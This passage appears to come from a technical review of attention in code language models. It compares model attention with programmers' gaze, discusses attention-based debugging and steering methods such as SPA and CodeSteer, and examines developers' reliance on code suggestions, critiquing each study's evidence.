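| CNN, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Copy attention's moderate agreement with programmers makes sense for this task. To name a method such as `updateState`, a programmer searches the body for words that could belong in the name, and copy attention selects such words. Regular attention serves a different purpose. A network that has to work out the structure of the code from its tokens may need the brackets in Pradel's example of a transformer that "wastes" attention on syntax.

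The study also found that strings were important to the developers but received little attention from the models. This looks like a weakness, because error messages often describe in plain English what a method is checking.

Models' attention matched programmers' more closely when the models' answers were accurate, which Paltenghi and Pradel take as a reason to build models that mimic people more closely. Easy methods could also produce this pattern. When the method body contains the right name, people and models both find it, and the model answers correctly. Comparing good and bad answers on equally difficult methods would separate the effect of easy methods from any benefit of attending to code as people do.

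In program repair, a model's attention can match developers' attention fairly well even when the model rarely produces a plausible patch. Huber and colleagues found that the correlation with developers' attention was 0.35 for SequenceR and 0.44 for Recoder, compared with 0.56 between developers. The developers fixed the bug in 68 of 98 attempts, but only 2 of each model's 80 top-ranked patches were plausible.

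### Attention to the words of a prompt

In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2024, preprint 2023), Kou, Chen and colleagues studied models that write Python functions from an English description. They measured attention to the words of that description, so their results don't show which code tokens receive attention.

For the human data, two of the researchers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 task descriptions from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They looked for data types, operations, conditions and properties such as "largest". Their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but they had settled on these categories together after the first 20 tasks. On average, they marked 7 of the 29.6 words in a description.

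The researchers tried twelve ways to calculate attention for five open models. Six used self-attention from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model processed the prompt or while it generated code. Four used gradients. The other two, which also work on GPT-4, change the prompt and measure the effect on the output. SHAP deletes words, while BERT masking replaces one word at a time with BERT's top prediction and measures how much the generated code changes.

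The next table gives the agreement between the programmers' words and each model's top ten, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

| Model | Tasks solved at first attempt | BERT masking | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | 3.6% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| PolyCoder | 5.6% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| GPT-J | 11.6% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| InCoder | 15.2% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
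| CodeGen | 23.7% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Kou and colleagues conclude that all six models consistently focus on different parts of the code than programmers do. They report that GPT-4 overlaps least with programmers and suggest that very large models may reason differently, but GPT-4 ranks last only under BERT masking. Under SHAP it has the highest agreement of the six, so the comparison doesn't support a claim about how GPT-4 reasons.

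Agreement with programmers is also only weakly related to a model's ability. The last-layer attention of CodeParrot, the weakest model, has the highest alpha in the study, 0.48.

Part of the mismatch comes from the scoring. If 7 words are important and a model's top 20 words include all of them, precision is only 35 percent and F1 is 52 percent, the highest possible score. Kou and colleagues read the models' average top-20 F1 under BERT masking, also 52 percent, as low. This comparison is approximate because descriptions vary in length, but the top-20 results can't show a mismatch. The top-10 results are better evidence of one, because the highest possible F1 is about 82 percent and the models reached only 46 to 52 percent.

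### Five patterns in 211 incorrect programs

Kou and colleagues then examined 211 incorrect programs, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4, for errors that attention could explain, and found five patterns.

| Pattern | Programs |
|---|---|
| The model did not attend to a condition | 6 |
| It did not attend to a descriptive word, such as "individual" | 13 |
| It did not attend to the operation, such as "count" | 6 |
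| It did not attend to a data type | 7 |
| It attended to the right word but wrote the wrong code for it | 25 |

These five patterns together cover 57 of the 211 incorrect programs, or 27 percent. In the largest group, however, attention was on the right words. For example, when asked for the nth Bell number, CodeGen attended to "bell" but wrote a function for factorials. It lacked the necessary knowledge, which a change in attention would not have supplied. Missing attention therefore accounts for at most 32 of the 211 errors, or 15 percent. For GPT-4, the five patterns together explained only 3 of 39 errors.

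Even the 15 percent needs a control, because a model's few most attended words will often leave out one of about seven important words even when its program is correct. The researchers didn't examine correct programs in the same way, so we don't know how much more often important words go unattended when a program fails.

They also showed 22 students CodeGen's output for eight tasks, with the ten most attended words highlighted according to three methods. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how well the highlights matched their own attention, the students gave SHAP 5.13, a gradient method 4.59 and self-attention 3.62. They also preferred SHAP as an explanation, though 14 of the 22 still didn't trust the model.

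The students' ratings conflict with the measured overlap. On the full set of tasks, the ten words the gradient method ranked highest for CodeGen matched the marked words better than SHAP's top ten did, with an F1 of 49 percent against 41 percent. The eight tasks may have been unusual, or people may judge highlights by something other than how many important words they contain.

### Gaze compared with SHAP

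*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) compares models with programmers at the level of code tokens, using the eye movements of 27 programmers who summarized 68 Java methods. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 with and without sample summaries in the prompt, StarCoder, Code Llama and an early transformer for code summarization. The GPT models' attention weights are not public, so the researchers measured token importance with SHAP instead.

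SHAP divides the credit for an output among the tokens. Suppose the probability that a summary includes the word "file" is 0.1 with both `readFile` and `load` hidden, 0.7 with only `readFile` visible, 0.2 with only `load` visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing `readFile` adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.65. Likewise, the value for `load` is 0.15, and the two values add up to the total increase of 0.8. Real code has too many possible orders to try them all, so SHAP estimates the average from a sample.

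For each pairing of a model with a gaze measure, the model's attention had a statistically significant correlation with programmers' gaze on at most 22 percent of the methods. These significant correlations averaged between −0.33 and 0.01. But the attention of any two models correlated significantly on 85 percent of the methods, with averages from 0.55 to 0.76.

This is good evidence that gaze and SHAP don't match in general, but it doesn't quite show that they are unrelated. Most of the significant correlations were close to either 0.5 or −0.5, so averaging them hides agreement on some methods and disagreement on others. The study also doesn't compare programmers with each other. Its human baseline compares the number of fixations with their duration in the same people, and these two measures are almost certain to correlate.

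An expert also rated the generated summaries for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and readability. None of these ratings was significantly related to how well the model's focus matched the programmers', with correlations between −0.13 and 0.13. However, this analysis covered only cases where the match or mismatch was statistically significant, and the published p-values imply there were about 48 of these out of 408. With that few cases, only a correlation above roughly 0.28 would have been significant, so a weak link between human-like focus and good summaries remains possible.

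Studies disagree about which token types models and programmers treat differently. The models tested in 2021 neglected strings, but Li and colleagues found that newer models relied more than people on literals, which include strings, and less on method calls. Su and McMillan describe the opposite for method calls. In their account, networks attend strongly to the names of called methods, while programmers look mostly at the arguments. These studies use different models and measures of importance, so none of these differences is yet established for code models in general.

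### Training with gaze statistics

If human attention is a good guide, training a model on it should help. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EYEMULATOR*, fine-tuned six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters in this way. They used recordings of 27 programmers to estimate how often people fixate each syntactic label, such as a loop or a variable declaration. The formula for the weight of token j in the training loss is

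$$w_j=1+\frac{1}{\log(\mathrm{freq}_j+2)}+\mathbb{E}[\theta_{s_j}]$$

The second term is larger for rare constructs. The third is the estimated probability that a programmer fixates a token with label s. For loops, the data contain 7,876 hits and 4,876 misses, so the probability is 0.62. If a loop construct occurs 1,000 times, its weight is 1 + 0.14 + 0.62 = 1.76, so a wrong prediction there is penalized 1.76 times as much as in ordinary training. The method also generates artificial reading paths from the order in which people moved between labels, and rewards the model for giving higher probability to tokens on those paths.

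EyeMulator improved scores in all 36 combinations of model, task and amount of data. The relative gains ranged from 4 to 34 percent in code completion, 5 to 18 percent in translation from Java to C#, and 1 to 32 percent in summarization.

The results are less reliable than this consistency suggests, because the developers selected the reported runs from several settings. Their "exact match" metric also accepts an output that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. If the reference is `return content;`, `return` alone would count as correct, so completion scores above 99 percent are hard to interpret.

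The most informative control replaces the gaze weights with random ones.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random weights | Gaze weights | Share of gain with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, completion | 81.9 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, translation | 24.1 | 52.4 | 65.7 | 68% |
| StarCoder, translation | 21.1 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, summarization | 22.8 | 30.2 | 33.9 | 67% |
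| StarCoder, summarization | 29.1 | 31.1 | 33.4 | 47% |

Random weights produce half to three quarters of the gain, even though they contain no information about where people look. The Llama row is the most reliable, because the other scores match an earlier round of experiments with much weaker baselines. In that row, gaze weights score 0.76 points higher than random weights, or ten of the 1,318 test examples.

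The remaining advantage in translation, about 13 points, may come from the gaze data. But removing only the gaze term, or only the rarity and path information, lowered DeepSeek-Coder's translation score almost as much as randomizing the weights did, and lowered StarCoder's slightly more. This would be surprising if each part contributed separately. A better control would be to shuffle the gaze weights among the labels and repeat the training with many random seeds.

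The loss weights determine which wrong predictions are penalized most, not where the model attends, so even a clear advantage for gaze weights wouldn't show that human-like attention helps. On 24 test examples per task, attention hardly changed after the training. A measure of how focused the attention was went from 0.80347 to 0.80345 in completion and from 0.76240 to 0.76273 in translation. The experiment shows that reweighting the loss can help, but only suggests that gaze is a good source of weights.

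Su and McMillan train the attention weights directly to match gaze. Their model's correlation with programmers' gaze was 0.45, 0.25 and 0.48 in the three studies, close to the agreement between programmers. The model's input includes the words that people fixated, which made the match easier. They tested whether the model predicts eye movements, but not whether it summarizes or repairs code better, so we still don't know whether human-like attention helps with such tasks.

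### Whether models should attend where people look

The best argument for judging model attention against human attention is that the comparison can expose shortcuts. If programmers solve a task by looking at certain tokens, those tokens are enough to solve it, and a model that ignores all of them is probably relying on something else. There is also some evidence that modeling human attention improves performance. In *Towards Modeling Human Attention from Eye Movements for Neural Source Code Summarization*, Bansal, Sharif and McMillan (2023) added a model of human gaze to a neural summarizer and found that its predictions improved.

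But people's eye movements partly reflect limits that a transformer doesn't share. A person sees only a small area sharply and has to choose where to look next, while an encoder processes every token at once. An experienced programmer can skip a semicolon because she already knows what it does, but a model may use it as a summary of the statement or as an attention sink. Low agreement with the programmer would not be a fault in either case.

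High agreement can be equally misleading, because people often start reading at the top and a decoder's causal mask favors early tokens. Even if a decoder spread its attention evenly, that attention could still correlate with human gaze. Researchers should check how much of the agreement remains after accounting for a token's position, length and type. None of the comparisons described here reports such a control.

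Agreement with programmers is also a poor way to compare the quality of models, as CodeParrot and Recoder show. It is more useful as a source of hypotheses about particular weaknesses. For example, researchers could test whether the low attention to strings seen in 2021 is a weakness without collecting more data from people. They could change an error message from "file not found" to "invalid password" and check whether the model's suggested method name changes too.

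## Using attention patterns to debug model failures

Developers could use attention to trace the cause of a model's mistakes if those mistakes came with a recognizable change in attention. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues looked for such changes in their fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT models, focusing on inputs that should have been easy. They concluded that a model fails when it attends too little to the token types that matter for its task. The evidence is weak, mainly because the failed cases also differ from the rest in length and a wrong output can itself change the attention scores.

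### Easy inputs with poor outputs

For translation and refinement, the researchers measured difficulty by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the input into the reference output. For summarization, they measured how much the words in the reference description overlap with the code tokens. They called the easiest third of the inputs "Easy", the third with the lowest BLEU "Low", and inputs in both groups "Easy-Low". The table gives the share of each test set that is Easy-Low, with the approximate number of functions in brackets.

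| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 11.70% (117) | 11.41% (114) |
| Python summarization | 5.87% (876) | 5.85% (873) |
| Java summarization | 5.12% (561) | 5.59% (612) |
| Refinement | 2.49% (163) | 4.37% (286) |

If difficulty were unrelated to BLEU, a third of a third of the functions, or 11.1 percent, would be Easy-Low. The share for translation is almost exactly that. "Easy" functions therefore get low scores about as often as any others, which suggests that the distance doesn't measure how hard a function is to translate.

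Length is a likely reason. The researchers don't mention dividing the distance by the length of the function, so a short function can count as easy because it has little text to change. But a single mistake lowers the BLEU score of a short function far more than that of a long one. If a translation of 10 tokens has one wrong token in the middle, 9 of the 10 tokens match the reference, but only 7 of the 9 adjacent pairs, 5 of the 8 triples and 3 of the 7 runs of four match. BLEU is the fourth root of the product of these fractions, here about 66 out of 100. For a translation of 100 tokens with one wrong token in the middle, it would be about 97.

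In refinement, by contrast, merely copying an easy input earns a high BLEU, which explains why so few refinement cases are Easy-Low.

### Long descriptions and extreme code lengths

The researchers inspected the outputs and attention weights of 100 randomly chosen Easy-Low cases by hand, then checked the patterns they noticed against the full test sets. One pattern was that summaries score low when the reference description is long. Most of the high BLEU scores occur with references of fewer than 50 characters. They acknowledge that this is often a weakness of BLEU, not of the model.

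They also found that the length and complexity of the code matter, but in different directions for different tasks.

| Task | Functions that are more common among Easy-Low cases |
|---|---|
| Refinement | More than 100 tokens, or many variables (a slight difference) |
| Translation | Fewer than 20 tokens (about half of the Easy-Low cases) |
| Java summarization | Few tokens, few variables and little nesting |
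| Python summarization | More than 80 tokens, or more than 8 variables |

They conclude that the models do badly on code at either extreme. A rule that covers both extremes would fit almost any result, so each task needs its own explanation. In refinement, for instance, the settings limit the output to 128 subwords. If that limit also applied during testing, a function of more than 100 tokens could easily exceed it, which would lower the model's BLEU score even if it had correctly identified the bug.

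Function length also has only a small effect on summary quality. In the researchers' first analysis, the average BLEU was 0.161 for functions shorter than 300 tokens and 0.149 for longer ones. The 256-token input limit alone could explain this difference.

### The change in attention

Finally, the researchers compared the Easy-Low cases with the whole test set, using the grouped scores for naming (method names and variables), structure (method calls, types and keywords) and other tokens. The table shows how many points higher or lower the Easy-Low scores were.

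| Task and model | Naming | Structure | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, CodeBERT | +6.49 | −7.92 | +1.43 |
| Translation, GraphCodeBERT | +6.90 | −8.38 | +1.48 |
| Java summarization, CodeBERT | −3.24 | +1.85 | +1.39 |
| Java summarization, GraphCodeBERT | −0.66 | +0.53 | +0.13 |
| Python summarization, CodeBERT | −1.59 | +1.27 | +0.33 |
| Python summarization, GraphCodeBERT | −0.96 | +0.63 | +0.33 |
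| Refinement, CodeBERT | +0.18 | −0.23 | +0.06 |
| Refinement, GraphCodeBERT | +0.33 | −0.30 | −0.03 |

The paper also prints the Easy-Low scores themselves, but an error in the structure column makes those rows add up to between 100.6 and 109.8 instead of 100. Subtracting the full-set scores from that column would give a rise of more than 8 points in refinement, where structure hardly changes. The differences in the table above add up to zero, apart from rounding, and are the figures to use.

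Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues point out that attention decreases for the token group each task relies on, which is structural tokens in translation and naming tokens in summarization. But in refinement the models also produced hundreds of Easy-Low outputs, and no group changed by more than 0.33 points, so a model can fail without a visible change in these scores. The changes in summarization are also small, and the researchers don't report a significance test or how much the scores vary between functions.

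Only translation shows a large change, and differences in function length could explain all of it. Suppose successes and failures of the same length have identical attention, and structure scores 33 in short functions and 53 in longer ones. If 10 percent of the test functions are short, the average over the whole test set is 51. If half of the failed functions are short, their average is 43. Structure then scores 8 points lower in failed translations only because a larger share of them are short.

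The researchers compare the failures with the whole test set, which includes the hard cases and the failures themselves. A fairer comparison would be with easy inputs that the model translated well. The researchers define this group, Easy-High, but don't report its attention scores. These successes should also match the failures in length, but short successes may be scarce. About 58 of CodeBERT's 117 Easy-Low translations have fewer than 20 tokens, and the researchers say that such functions make up only a very small part of the 1,000 in the test set.

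A change that remained after this comparison could still be a result of the failure rather than its cause, because encoder-decoder attention tends to follow the token that the decoder is copying. If a model translated the signature of `readFile` and then stopped, `load` would score low because the model never wrote the call, and the low score would not show why the model stopped.

### Strengthening the influence of the prompt

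Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues asked whether amplifying the attention on selected token types would improve code models. Such an experiment could separate cause from effect. The closest experiments since then use decoder-only models and select tokens by their role in the task instead of their type.

In *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, Tian and Zhang (2025) measured last-layer attention in five code models and found that the share on the user's prompt fell as the models generated more code. They call this attention dilution and suspect that it leads to code that misses requirements. But the share would fall even if a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, so only a steeper fall would suggest that the prompt gets too little attention. With evenly spread attention, a 100-token prompt would receive 50 percent of the attention after 100 generated tokens and 25 percent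 after 300.

They also found that incorrect programs were 40 to 96 percent longer than correct ones at each of three difficulty levels. This fits their explanation, but harder tasks within a level probably also need longer programs.

Their method, Selective Prompt Anchoring (SPA), runs the model twice for each new token. The first run uses the full prompt, and the second hides a chosen part of it, the anchored text, behind neutral placeholders. SPA then combines the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities for the next token:

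$$\text{logits}_{\omega}=\omega\,f(E)+(1-\omega)\,f(E^{\text{mask}})$$

Here f(E) contains the logits for the full prompt, f(E^mask) contains the logits when the anchored text is hidden, and ω is the anchoring strength. Setting ω = 1 leaves the output unchanged. As an example with invented logits, suppose a user asks for a method that reads a file, and the model has to choose between `load` and `save`.

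| | `load` | `save` |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| Request hidden | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| SPA with ω = 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.10 |

The request raises the logit of `load` by 1 and leaves the logit of `save` unchanged. SPA adds another 0.25 to the logit of `load`, so the model now writes `load`.

SPA measures how much the anchored text affects the output and amplifies that effect, without editing any attention weights. If this improves the code, the prompt had too little influence on the output, but the improvement doesn't show that low attention caused the original errors.

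Tian and Zhang tested six models. The next table gives the percentage of HumanEval's 164 Python tasks that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Without SPA | SPA on every task | SPA only after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono 350M | 15.3 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.4 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.6 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 33.6 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
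| StarCoder2 15B | 67.7 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 81.7 | 84.7 | 86.2 |

The paper's main results, in the last column, show an average gain of 7.4 points. This overstates the benefit of anchoring, because SPA runs only when the first program has failed one of the benchmark's tests. It therefore can't break a correct program, and any method that makes a different second attempt would probably gain something. When SPA runs on every task, the average gain is 4.7 points, which is a better estimate of what anchoring contributes. On two harder benchmarks, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, the gains were only 1.6 and 1.9 points, even though SPA ran only after a failed test.

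The gains also depend on tuning. The best anchoring strength on HumanEval ranged from 1.05 to 1.60, and a strength tuned for one model lowered the other models' HumanEval scores by 0.3 points on average. Tian and Zhang nevertheless report that a fixed value of 1.25 helps in every setting.

### The choice of anchored words

Anchoring the whole task description raised HumanEval scores by 5.5 points on average. Adding the prompt's test cases to the anchored text reduced the gain to 5.1 points, and adding both the tests and the code reduced it to 4.8. The gain was smallest, at 3.7 points, when Tian and Zhang anchored only the words that programmers had marked as essential in the study by Kou and colleagues.

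This result counts against the idea that models fail because they neglect a few important words. Tian and Zhang suggest that a model needs different words at different steps, so strengthening a small fixed selection may distract it. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method uses SPA to strengthen different parts of the context as the reasoning proceeds, and it did better than a version that always strengthened the same tokens.

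Tian and Zhang don't report a control that anchors the same number of randomly chosen words. Without it, we can't tell from the 3.7 points whether the marked words matter more than others. Exaggerating the effect of any part of the description might help, since every part comes from the user's request.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers changed a code model's internal vectors in directions associated with correct or incorrect code, then measured its attention to the prompt. Changes in the correct-code direction raised the share of attention on test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and changes in the incorrect-code direction lowered it by 12.7. Both lowered the share on the problem description. The researchers conclude that success depends on attending to the tests. But they changed attention only indirectly, by changing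 the vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that more attention to tests would produce better code.

Tian and Zhang also cite prompt length as evidence for dilution. SPA gained 1.1 points on the shortest third of HumanEval prompts and 11.7 on the longest, which they attribute to worse dilution with long prompts. But a longer prompt should keep a larger share of attention when the generated code has the same length. The figures are also inconsistent with the main results. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the gains on the three thirds average 12.9 points, but SPA gained only 3.1 points across all tasks.

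PASTA, an earlier method, tests amplified attention more directly by raising the attention weights on chosen tokens inside selected heads. On HumanEval, it improved three general language models by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 7.3 for SPA. The smaller gain could reflect a weakness of PASTA rather than of editing attention in general. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) edits the keys so that chosen tokens receive more attention, and reports clear gains on English tasks such as resolving conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge.

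### Steering attention through obfuscated code

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand, for example by renaming variables or adding code that does nothing. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, tested whether models cope better with such programs when their attention shifts to the statements that determine the result. Their method, CodeSteer, changes the attention weights themselves. Take an obfuscated version of `readFile`:

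```java
String m1(String v1) {
    int v3 = 0;
    v3 += 0;
    String v2 = load(v1);
    return v2;
}
```

CodeSteer first analyzes the program without running it. It follows the input `v1` forward to everything that depends on it, and the returned value backward to everything that can affect it. It keeps the code on both paths, here `v1`, `load` and `v2`, along with any conditions that control whether that code runs. The variable `v3` is on neither path. CodeSteer then gives each token k a relevance p(k) and adjusts its attention weight A(k):

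$$\tilde A(k)=\frac{A(k)\,(p(k)+\varepsilon)^{\beta}}{\sum_j A(j)\,(p(j)+\varepsilon)^{\beta}}$$

The small constant ε keeps irrelevant tokens from losing all their attention, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to `v1`, 0.2 to `v2` and 0.6 to `v3`, with relevances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If ε is 0.05 and β is 1, the new weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

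CodeSteer applies the adjustment only while the model writes its answer, and only to about a quarter of the heads in some of the later layers. It chooses the heads that already attend most to relevant code in a small calibration set.

The models had to classify a given check on a Java program's result as true or false. The programs came from the HumanEval-X and CruxEval-X benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the first attempt, averaged over four kinds of obfuscation. The last column is the share of the lost accuracy that steering recovered.

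| Model and benchmark | Original code | Obfuscated | Obfuscated, steered | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval-X | 76.5 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CruxEval-X | 83.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, HumanEval-X | 77.7 | 68.3 | 74.9 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, CruxEval-X | 79.0 | 66.9 | 70.3 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HumanEval-X | 94.6 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CruxEval-X | 92.1 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 81% |
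| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, HumanEval-X | 90.3 | 80.2 | 87.3 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, CruxEval-X | 91.6 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 49% |

Steering helped in all eight rows. Rong and colleagues also tried naming the relevant tokens in the prompt and asking the model to focus on them. Prompting recovered less than steering in seven rows and about the same in the other.

The largest recovery came after identifier renaming. On HumanEval-X, renaming lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 76.5 to 40.2 percent, and steering raised it to 78.3 percent. The 40.2 percent score is suspiciously low because the questions are true-or-false, and guessing would be right half the time if both answers were equally common. Rong and colleagues found that wrong answers were more often malformed or impossible to parse, so steering may have helped partly by getting models to answer in a usable form.

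Steering helped with some kinds of obfuscation but not others. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy from 63.8 to 71.3 percent when the programs contained decoy branches, and from 67.5 to 74.6 percent when their loops had a different form. But accuracy stayed at about 67 percent when `a+b` became `(a^b)+2*(a&b)`, and at about 71 percent when the branches of a condition were swapped. In the last two cases, the model has to work out what an expression means, and paying more attention to the expression doesn't give it that ability. More attention also wouldn't have corrected the largest group of errors that Kou and colleagues found.

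Rong and colleagues don't report a random-token control either, such as shuffling the relevance scores among the program's tokens and steering with the same strength. This control matters because random weights alone produced much of EyeMulator's gain. They also don't report how steering affects the model's scores on the original code. If it improved those scores too, part of the "recovery" would be a general benefit unrelated to obfuscation.

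One alternative explanation is that steering makes the model reason more before it answers. Among Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers on obfuscated code, the share without an explanation fell from 21.9 to 15.1 percent with steering. But the explanations were only 7 percent longer, and they mentioned 4.4 relevant statements on average instead of 2.5. This suggests that the choice of tokens matters, but steering with shuffled scores would test that directly.

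The same study includes a more recent search for attention patterns in failures. When Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly on obfuscated code, many heads in its last four layers shifted attention from the instructions toward the code. This shift was largely absent when it answered incorrectly. As in the Easy-Low analysis, the correct and incorrect groups contain different programs, so program difficulty could explain both the wrong answers and the different attention.

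### Strong attention with little effect

Removing an attention link and measuring how the output changes tests more directly whether the link matters. Jacopin (2026) did this in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* for the links from test markers to the function under test, comparing Python tests inside a function's documentation with Rust tests in a separate block.

In StarCoder2-3B, the Python markers attended about three times as strongly to the function as the Rust markers, but removing the links changed the model's predictions about 70 times as much in Rust as in Python. Jacopin measured attention and the effect of removal at different layers, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, a developer who looked only at the layer with the clearest attention pattern would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which links matter. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, both measures were higher for Python.

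Jacopin then amplified the Rust links to see whether models would keep the tests from the prompt in their output. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, successes rose from 0 to 2 out of 5 prompts, which could be mistaken for a fix. In a larger trial, they rose from 7 to 10 out of 50, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.30).

### A worked diagnosis of `readFile`

Suppose a summarization model describes the original `readFile` method as "Returns the file name", when the correct summary is "Returns the file contents". All figures in this example are invented.

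The developer first looks at the encoder-decoder attention at the step where the model generated "name", because an average over the whole summary would include the correct words. The method has 19 tokens, so even attention would give each one 5.3 percent. `load` receives 2.1 percent, or 0.4 times the even share. The two occurrences of `filename` together receive 21 percent, twice their even share. She suspects the model did not use the call and took the word "name" from the parameter.

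She then checks whether this pattern is specific to failures. She collects 40 methods that the model described wrongly in a similar way and 40 that it described correctly, matched for length, number of calls and kind of method name. If called methods receive 0.4 times the even share in both groups, low attention to `load` can't explain the error. Suppose instead that the average is 1.1 for the successes and 0.5 for the failures. She shuffles the labels "success" and "failure" 1,000 times and finds a gap this large only twice, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

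Next, she changes the suspected tokens. Deleting `load` leaves `String content = (filename);`, which is valid Java and makes the method actually return the file name. A model that used `load` should therefore become more confident in "name". Renaming `filename` to `v1` removes the misleading word without changing the method's behavior. As a control, she renames `content` to `text`, which is about equally informative. She records the probability of each word after "Returns the file".

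| Version of the method | "name" | "contents" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| `load` deleted | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| `filename` becomes `v1` | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| `content` becomes `text` | 0.54 | 0.31 |

She can conclude from these results that the parameter's name caused the error in this method and that `load` had almost no influence. She could guess the cause from the attention pattern, but she needed the renaming to confirm it. If deleting `load` had raised the probability of "name" to 0.85, the model would have been using the call despite the low attention on it, perhaps through neighboring tokens.

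If a decoder-only model had written the method itself, its own earlier output could also have caused the failure. Suppose it wrote `String content = filename;` and then returned `content`. With TokenScope, the inspection tool that Esmaeili describes, the developer can replace `filename` with `load` and let the model continue from there. If the rest of the method is then correct, the failure began with that token. Attention alone might not have led her to it, since ACTOR's developers found little overlap between mispredicted and highly attended tokens.

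Before changing the model, she repeats the deletion and renaming on the other 39 failures. If only 12 of the 40 respond as `readFile` did, misleading parameter names explain just 30 percent of these errors. She can then try amplifying the attention on called methods in new test cases, and apply the same amplification to randomly chosen tokens for comparison. If amplifying random tokens helps just as much, the improvement doesn't come from the extra attention to the call.

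## Whether attention by token type helps developers trust code recommendations

The developer who diagnosed `readFile` had 80 sorted examples and could rerun the model on altered code. A programmer deciding whether to accept a suggestion usually has no such examples and can't rerun the model. Haji Mohammadkhani lists helping with this decision among the uses of explanations, along with debugging, detecting bias and judging whether a model is fit for deployment. Attention by token type might help the programmer because a sensible pattern is evidence that the model is reliable, or because seeing the pattern helps her tell good suggestions from bad ones. Either claim could be true without the other, since a reliable model could come with a confusing display, and a good display could help people catch an unreliable model's mistakes.

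### Appropriate reliance

More trust isn't always better. Developers rely on a model appropriately when they accept its correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), on coding assistants and security, attributes the framework for this idea to Lee and See's research on automation. In a hypothetical set of 100 suggestions, 70 of them correct, a developer who trusted the model enough to accept them all would accept 30 wrong ones.

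| | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 18 | 12 | 68 |
| Persuasive display | 66 | 4 | 27 | 3 | 69 |
| Informative display | 63 | 7 | 6 | 24 | 87 |

The persuasive display raises the number of accepted suggestions from 74 to 93. The developer accepts ten more correct suggestions but also nine more wrong ones, and so makes only one more good decision overall. A company that counted only acceptances would prefer this display to the informative one, which lowers acceptances to 69. If accepting a bug does more harm than rejecting working code, the persuasive display is worse than no explanation.

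People's reports of their own trust can also mislead. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet felt more confident that their code was secure.

### From a sensible pattern to a reliable model

In the bubble-sort argument, a model that relies on layout deserves less trust. Arguing the reverse, that a model with a sensible attention pattern deserves more trust, takes five steps.

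| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| On a test set, the model attends most to the token types that matter for the task. | Researchers can say which types matter before they see the scores. |
| So the model uses those tokens. | Attention is faithful to what determines the output. |
| So it has learned the task. | A model that uses the right tokens also uses them correctly. |
| So it will work on new code. | New code resembles the test set, or the model has learned something that carries over. |
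| So this suggestion deserves trust. | What holds on average holds in this case. |

GraphCodeBERT is a clear counterexample to the third premise, since it wrote far worse summaries than CodeBERT despite attending more to names.

Attention could help at the fourth step, because an odd attention pattern might reveal a shortcut that works throughout the test set, which accuracy on that set can't reveal. But anyone who can average attention over a test set with known answers can also measure accuracy on it, which is more direct evidence of reliability. Reformatting or renaming the test functions and measuring accuracy again would also be a better check for such shortcuts.

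Average attention by token type does not show whether a developer should trust a particular recommendation. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe a model as a whole, from local ones, which explain one prediction. Their scores by token type are global, so CodeBERT's score for method names is the same whether the summary a programmer is reading is good or bad.

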